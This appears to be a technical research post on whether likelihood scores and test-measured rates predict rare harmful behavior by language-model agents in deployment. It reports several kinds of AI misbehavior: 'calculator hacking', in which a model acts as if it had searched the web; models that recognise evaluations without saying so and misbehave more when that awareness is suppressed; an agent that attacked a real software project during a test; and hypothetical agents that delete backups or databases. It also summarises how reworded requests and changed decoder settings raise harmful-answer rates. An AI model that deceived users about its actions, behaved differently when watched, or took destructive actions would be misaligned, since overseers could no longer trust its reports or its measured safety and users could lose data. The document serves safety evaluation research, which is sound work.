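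These results support the idea behind typicality tests, but only as a way to screen out bad writing. Neither study included agent trajectories. Meister and colleagues asked about fluency and naturalness in stories, and about quality and accuracy in summaries. An agent's log could score well on all of these criteria and still describe an action no administrator would take.

### Why matched pairs are easier

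The best evidence that likelihood can measure plausibility comes from pairs of nearly identical sentences. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues, 2024) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models on such pairs. It counted how often each model gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability, and compared the results with human ratings.

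| Less plausible sentence | What changed | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher. | Swapped roles, impossible | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the battle. | "Battle" replaced "award" | 91–93% | 99% |
| The boy tutored the nanny. | Swapped roles, unlikely | 71–82% | 95% |

Comparing the sentences' likelihoods was usually more reliable than asking the model which sentence was more plausible. Most of the questions the researchers tried produced answers no better than chance, though one worked well with Mistral. Instruction tuning usually made little difference, but it lowered Mistral's score on the hardest pairs from 82 to 73 percent.

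Comparing a matched pair of sentences works well because the two have nearly the same length and often the same words. Word frequency therefore affects both probabilities about equally, and most of the remaining difference comes from plausibility. Two unrelated trajectories also differ in length, vocabulary and the number of ways to phrase each step, and these differences can easily affect the probabilities more than one implausible action does.

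The two-token model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, shows how ordinary variation between runs can outweigh the effect of an improbable action. Suppose it produces two 500-token runs, and one contains an action 1,000 times less probable than the alternative in the other. This action lowers the run's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats. But the difference between two ordinary runs of that length has a standard deviation of about 21 nats, so the run with the improbable action will still have the higher likelihood about 37 percent of the time. If the two runs were identical apart from that action, the ranking would always be right. If one run were 100 tokens longer, its log-likelihood would be lower by another 32.5 nats on average.

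Kauf and colleagues found a second reason to be careful with whole-sequence probabilities when they tested sentences in context. "The girl had a little beak" is strange after a sentence about a cute child but reasonable after one about a girl dressed as a canary. The models gave the key word, such as "beak", a higher probability in the sensible context for 90 to 99 percent of items, but they gave the whole sentence a higher probability there for only 76 to 84 percent. Once the models had processed the odd word, they adjusted to it and sometimes gave the following words a higher probability than they did in the sensible context.

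The same thing could happen in an agent's trajectory. An agent might be very unlikely to delete a production database, but once it has done so, a message confirming the deletion is no longer very improbable.

An evaluator could avoid both problems by comparing alternatives at the same point in the same run. For example, they could stop an agent just before it frees up disk space and compare the total probability of commands that delete temporary files with the total probability of commands that delete backups. This comparison measures what the agent is likely to do at that point. It doesn't show whether an administrator would do the same, partly because, as Kauf and colleagues note, people tend to write about what is new or unusual rather than what everyone knows.

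### Sharpened sampling

High likelihood can also be a sign that an answer is correct. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the reasoning of base models by sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which the weight of each complete sequence is its original probability raised to a power α:

P_α(y) ∝ P(y)^α

With an α of 4, a sequence that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Braverman and colleagues' entropy correction uses the same kind of formula. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random position in a draft, have the model rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version based on how probable it is and how likely the rewriting process was to produce it. On one benchmark, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

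The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). The last row shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
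| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Much of the gain came from lowering the temperature, but sharpening whole sequences added several points. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached the same sharpened distribution with a faster algorithm, which matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Karan and Du caution that maximizing likelihood isn't the best strategy, and an α of 4 worked better than larger values.

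The benefit may be limited to fairly short problems with correct answers. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tried a similar sharpening on open-ended text in 2020. They discarded every sample above the turning point to avoid the likelihood trap, but the results were still worse than ordinary token-by-token decoding.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's method on longer problems. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it brought no consistent gain. It also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent and the share without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. A method that favors likely sequences can therefore produce degenerate text again when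 outputs are long.

Sharpening also changes how often behaviors occur. Suppose an agent either inspects a log, which leads to one trajectory with a probability of 0.4, or retries a command, which leads to three trajectories with a probability of 0.2 each. Retrying is more common, at 60 percent. With an α of 2, inspecting has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and retrying has a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so inspecting becomes more common, at 57 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead raises the probability of retrying at the first choice to 69 percent. Sharpening favors behaviors with few variants, which may help find a correct answer but would distort an estimate of how often each behavior occurs.

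### How post-training narrows outputs

Most of the evidence on degenerate modes comes from models that had little or no post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, so a deployed agent's most likely outputs may be quite different.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model 3.2. The trained model consistently began with "Alright". Making the base model start with this word raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the improvement from training.

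The researchers then let the base model write the responses but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. A small share of tokens can therefore change a whole response, even though the other tokens supply most of the terms in its log-likelihood. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

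Post-training may narrow the outputs of larger models more. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger post-trained models' outputs varied less in meaning, while larger base models were no less diverse than smaller ones. Diversity also fell with more post-training examples. But some of the lost variety isn't useful. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human preferences keep more diversity than others when researchers count only high-quality outputs.

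Narrowing a model's output distribution could make likelihood a better guide to what an agent will do, because probability is spread over fewer wordings, but it doesn't make it better at showing what a person would find believable. If an agent starts with "Alright" 99.9 percent of the time, any other opening lowers a response's probability by a factor of roughly 1,000 or more, although the opening has nothing to do with realism.

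### Imitation and unprecedented behavior

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model that imitates trustworthy people can't always give untrustworthy behavior a negligible probability, because the people's past behavior gives too little evidence of what they would do in a new situation.

The argument concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act. The imitator first gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses count for more. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the record.

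Suppose one hypothesis predicts an administrator's behavior well. A second makes identical predictions until a certain error message first appears, and then predicts that the administrator will delete every file. If the message has never appeared, both fit the record equally well, and the second is less probable only because its extra rule makes it longer. If the rule adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight.

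The same construction works for each of the imitator's hypotheses, so after the message appears, the imitator must assign the mass deletion a probability of at least about one in a million, even if the administrator would never do it. If the deletion is a fixed series of actions, this minimum doesn't depend on the length of the series. An ordinary 500-token session at 1 nat per token has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The deletion is then far more probable than any particular ordinary session, for the same reason that an empty string can be more probable than any good answer.

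More data helps very slowly. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They focus mainly on reinforcement learning that penalizes an agent for departing from an imitative model. Such an agent could wait for something unprecedented and then follow a simple strategy that earns a high reward with little penalty. A search for unsafe trajectories above a likelihood cutoff is similar because it also looks for extreme outcomes among sequences to which an imitative model assigns a high enough probability. It could find simple, strange behavior that the imitated people would never engage in.

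No real model is an ideal imitator, and the theorem doesn't establish how much probability a real one gives to such behavior. Cohen and colleagues found some support in an experiment that used the language model Mixtral as the imitator. Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviors very low probability, and an agent trained with a penalty for departing from Mixtral exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

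If the deployed agent is the imitator, a one-in-a-million probability means it will delete the files about once in every million times the message appears. If the evaluator is using the imitator to predict what a human administrator would do, the same probability only reflects uncertainty about that person.

### Consequences for a likelihood cutoff

A degenerate most probable sequence doesn't by itself undermine a cutoff, because the cutoff admits every sequence above a minimum probability. The judge can ignore empty or repetitive outputs if they are harmless. Lin and colleagues also set a separate cutoff for each length, so a very probable empty response doesn't affect which 500-token trajectories pass.

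Degeneracy can still be a problem among sequences of the same length, because a very predictable sequence can raise the baseline Lₙ, as in the earlier example of an agent stuck in a loop. The repetitive continuation about the Atlanta Falcons had a log-likelihood of −14. Its squared probability is *e*⁻²⁸, so the baseline for 30 tokens is at least that high. With an ε of one in 10,000, the cutoff is then at least −37.2 nats. The reasonable continuation, at −74, would fall below it by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Every sequence above the cutoff would also have a log-likelihood above −58, in the range where human ratings were falling.

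An evaluator who estimated the baseline from 1,000 samples would probably miss this, because the repetitive continuation has a probability below one in a million.

Truncation doesn't remove loops of this kind, since top-k and top-p sampling always keep the most probable tokens. Low temperatures make the loops more common, as in the GPT-2 results. If the loops are harmless, they also raise the safety score by adding safe probability to the in-budget set.

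A typicality test would remove many loops, but it could also hide a real danger. If a deployed agent gets stuck repeating a destructive command in one run out of 1,000, a safety estimate should count that run, however unrealistic it looks.

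## Whether probabilities measured in tests carry over to deployment

Suppose an evaluator has calculated exactly how often an agent deletes a database on a test, and the rate is one run in 10,000. That rate holds for the test's prompt, tools, environment and decoder. It may be very different for a customer who words the task differently, or whose server returns an error that never came up in the test.

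The rate in deployment is an average over all the contexts in which the agent works:

R = Σ P(c) × F(c)

A context c includes the instructions, the user's request, the available tools and how the environment responds. F(c) is how often the behavior occurs in that context under the deployed decoder, and P(c) is the share of runs with that context. The agent's probabilities determine F(c), but P(c) depends on customers, attackers and other people's servers, so an evaluator has to get P(c) from another source.

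### Rewording the request

F(c) can change greatly when a request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewrites generally kept the original meaning and were not designed as attacks. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate how often several models would answer each version harmfully, and these probabilities often shifted by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two requests picked at random, each with the rewrite that had the highest estimated probability of a harmful answer.

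| Request and model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| First request, Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| First request, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| First request, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second request, Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Second request, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Second request, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

The smallest of these estimates are too low to check by repeated sampling, but a few dozen ordinary samples would confirm a rate of 19 or 45 percent. Angell and colleagues sampled from the rewrites with the highest estimates and, as expected, got harmful answers after fewer attempts.

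The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 wordings, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewrite, but one bad wording can account for most of the average rate. Suppose users who make the second request to Phi-4 choose evenly among the original and its 25 rewrites. If only the worst rewrite led to harm, the average rate would still be 0.7 percent, about 7,900 times the rate for the original wording. An evaluator who tested only the original would have a precise rate for a wording that few users use exactly.

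### Changing the decoder

Test results also depend on the decoder settings. Boa found unsafe responses from Llama 3.1 8B for 24 percent of prompts, and for more than 90 percent once the model used top-k sampling. Lin and colleagues also varied the temperature and the top-p threshold. For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search failed to find an unsafe response only under the default settings.

Lin and colleagues suspect that safety training has overfitted to the default decoder, so that some prompts look safe only because developers trained and tested the model with those settings. The search may also explain part of the result. One alternative setting was a top-p of 0.8, which at the same temperature permits only tokens that the default of 0.9 also permits. If they kept the default temperature, any unsafe response found at 0.8 was also possible under the default settings, and the search may have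 missed it there because of the time limit or the cutoff.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) provides some evidence on how often failures occur, rather than on whether testing discovers them. It ran the same prompts repeatedly at different temperatures and measured the failure rates, which stayed broadly stable for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For GPT-OSS 20B, failures became less common as the temperature rose.

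The decoder is the easiest condition in a context to reproduce, because the developer usually chooses it. An evaluator can test with the deployed settings and repeat the test for any other settings customers can select.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

No evaluator can test every request that users will make, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a small set of queries to a much larger one. It starts with each query's elicitation probability, F(c), which is the chance that a sampled output shows a given behavior. It then aims to predict, for example, the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000.

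The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score higher. If the tail of the scores resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard shapes for extreme values, the points lie close to a straight line:

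ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a. Reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 will be above 10⁻² and one in 100,000 above 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 queries might not produce any harmful answers, yet the forecast would be that a deployment 100 times as large will probably include a query that produces one a tenth of the time.

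The researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared their forecasts with the true maximums for up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the maximum for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too optimistic 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme value method.

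Most of these tests used the probability of one handwritten sentence as a proxy for the probability of harm, so their accuracy figures measure how well the method predicts that sentence. This proxy may not rank queries correctly. Suppose query A has a 10⁻¹² chance of eliciting the sentence and a 1 percent chance of eliciting some harmful answer, while query B's chances are 10⁻⁹ and 0.01 percent. The method would rank B as more dangerous, although B elicits harmful answers only a hundredth as often as A.

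The researchers acknowledge this and ran a smaller test. They sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telling keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. This test is better evidence, although a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer.

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30 percent of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the chance that the worst of the rest would exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because they appear to have split the rewrites at random. If so, nearly all 309 requests had rewrites in both groups, whereas real users will also ask for things that are not on the evaluator's list.

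### Why extrapolation can be too optimistic

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the extreme value method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

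They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the line stays straight far beyond the tested queries, which is not true of many common distributions. The other is that the test includes the most dangerous kinds of query. In an artificial game where users try to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum set the share of specially optimized attacks at 0.32 percent of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. The ten highest test scores usually come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them cannot be used to predict how the model responds to the attacks.

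The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and the original study didn't test cases where the sources differ. Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks in the password game and their deployment prompts from the others. The forecast's squared error, measured on log probabilities, rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

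Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The training requires many prompts that resemble those in deployment, so a developer still needs to know roughly what users will ask.

### The likelihood of inputs

A language model can estimate P(c) by assigning a probability to a user's message or an error report, just as it does to its own output. But a user's message comes from someone else, so the model's probability for it is only a prediction, and calibration matters even if the agent's probabilities for its own actions are exact.

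Earlier work used the likelihood of inputs to keep safety tests realistic, because automated attacks often produce gibberish that no ordinary user would type. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacking model to write text that would lead another model to produce unsafe content, and rewarded the attacker when the model under attack gave that text low perplexity. The idea was adapted from the search for likely failures in tests of autonomous vehicles. Against Llama-3.1 8B, the attacks succeeded 5.1 times as often as those of earlier methods, with inputs that the paper describes as 2.1 times more likely.

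The second figure is a per-token ratio, because Hardy and colleagues define likelihood as the inverse of perplexity. A ratio of 2.1 per token would make a 20-token input about 3 million times more probable as a whole. Neither number measures how often people write such inputs.

Low perplexity made sense for their purpose. They tested base models that continue a conversation, and a base model could write the attacker's lines itself. Fluent attacks are also harder to filter out. But perplexity is a doubtful measure of what users will type. Real requests contain typing errors, pasted logs and half-finished code, which are common but can have high perplexity. Perplexity can also be low for a polished paragraph that no customer would write.

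An evaluator could check a model's predictions of inputs against records of real conversations. If simulated customers ask the agent to clear old backups in one conversation in 1,000, and real customers do so in one in 100, the simulation underestimates how often the request occurs by a factor of ten. Any estimate based on the simulation of how often the agent deletes backups would also be too low.

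### The likelihood of the environment's replies

Whether test probabilities carry over to deployment also depends on the environment's replies. Lin and colleagues treat these replies as deterministic in their agent study, so their safety score applies only to an environment where a given command always produces the same result.

Tools sometimes fail in deployment, and an agent may be more likely to behave badly when they do. Suppose tools fail in 2 percent of runs, and the agent takes a destructive shortcut in 5 percent of those runs but in only 0.01 percent of the others. It then takes the shortcut in about 0.11 percent of all runs. A test environment whose tools always worked would give a rate of 0.01 percent, about 11 times too low, even if the evaluator calculated the agent's own probabilities perfectly.

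### Tests built from real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test contexts from its records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next response. A grading model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior.

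The method counts how often each behavior occurs and uses no sequence probabilities. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the counts automatically weight contexts by P(c).

Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on those prompts.

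The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster could get a high one just by assuming that rates would not change. Some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption for GPT-5.4, and their method was no more accurate on average. The method was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is therefore most useful for anticipating changes, which developers most need to know about when deciding on a release.

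The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations, so that only the technical setup differed from deployment. Most of the large errors remained. Without the differences in setup, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

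Agents are harder to test this way because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools, drawing on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, a coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The original record helped it reproduce tool failures, which the researchers say often lead to misaligned behavior.

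A judge model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own contexts with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs. This is encouraging, but a new agent may take a different path from the recorded one, which would make the original record less helpful.

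Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data, and the predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 63.9 percent of the time. Public chat data may be much less useful for agents, whose work depends on files and tools that WildChat doesn't contain.

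Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, which would apply importance sampling to the contexts.

### When a model suspects a test

A test can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. If a model detects an evaluation and acts more carefully, the measured frequency of misbehavior is correct for contexts that look like tests but too low for others.

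Tests are usually easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 explicitly raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real deployments.

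A model may recognize a test without saying so in its output. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 percent.

Whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test seems to depend on the model and the test. Researchers can test this by using activation steering to make a model less inclined to think it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in some cases, made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that a similar technique had significant effects on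 safety in open-source reasoning models, and that these effects differed between models.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and saw only a limited change in their answers. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such statements caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for each agent instead of applying a standard correction.

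Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes a server is simulated may attack it when it would have left a real one alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined how models reasoned in simulated environments after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a UK government test. Most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. A single run often contained both statements that the services were real and statements that they were simulated, so it can be hard to tell what the model believed when it acted.

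Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs when it suspects a test and once in 100 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 98 percent of evaluation runs and 5 percent of deployment runs, it will misbehave in about 0.03 percent of evaluation runs and 0.95 percent of deployment runs, about 32 times the rate. Calculating sequence probabilities more precisely wouldn't reduce this gap.

### Checking forecasts against deployment logs

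Developers could settle much of this by publishing forecasts of behavior rates before a release and comparing them with deployment logs. They would need to fix the definition of each behavior, the judge and the decoder in advance. For the same sample of real contexts, they could make one forecast from the frequency in ordinary samples, one from the safety score of a search with a likelihood cutoff, and one from the previous agent's rate. If the score predicted changes in behavior rates as well as ordinary samples did, including on long runs, that would be good evidence that a cutoff can inform deployment decisions. No such comparison appears to have been published for a likelihood cutoff.

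The developer should also have the current agent replay its own logged contexts, as Williams and colleagues did. If the replayed rates differ from the logged ones, the test environment is causing the difference, and forecasts for a new agent will probably be wrong for the same reason.

A million logged runs would be enough to check a forecast of one in 10,000, since they would contain about 100 cases. A behavior that occurs once in 10 million runs would take about a billion logged runs to measure equally well, and the judge would have to raise false alarms in fewer than one in 10 million runs.
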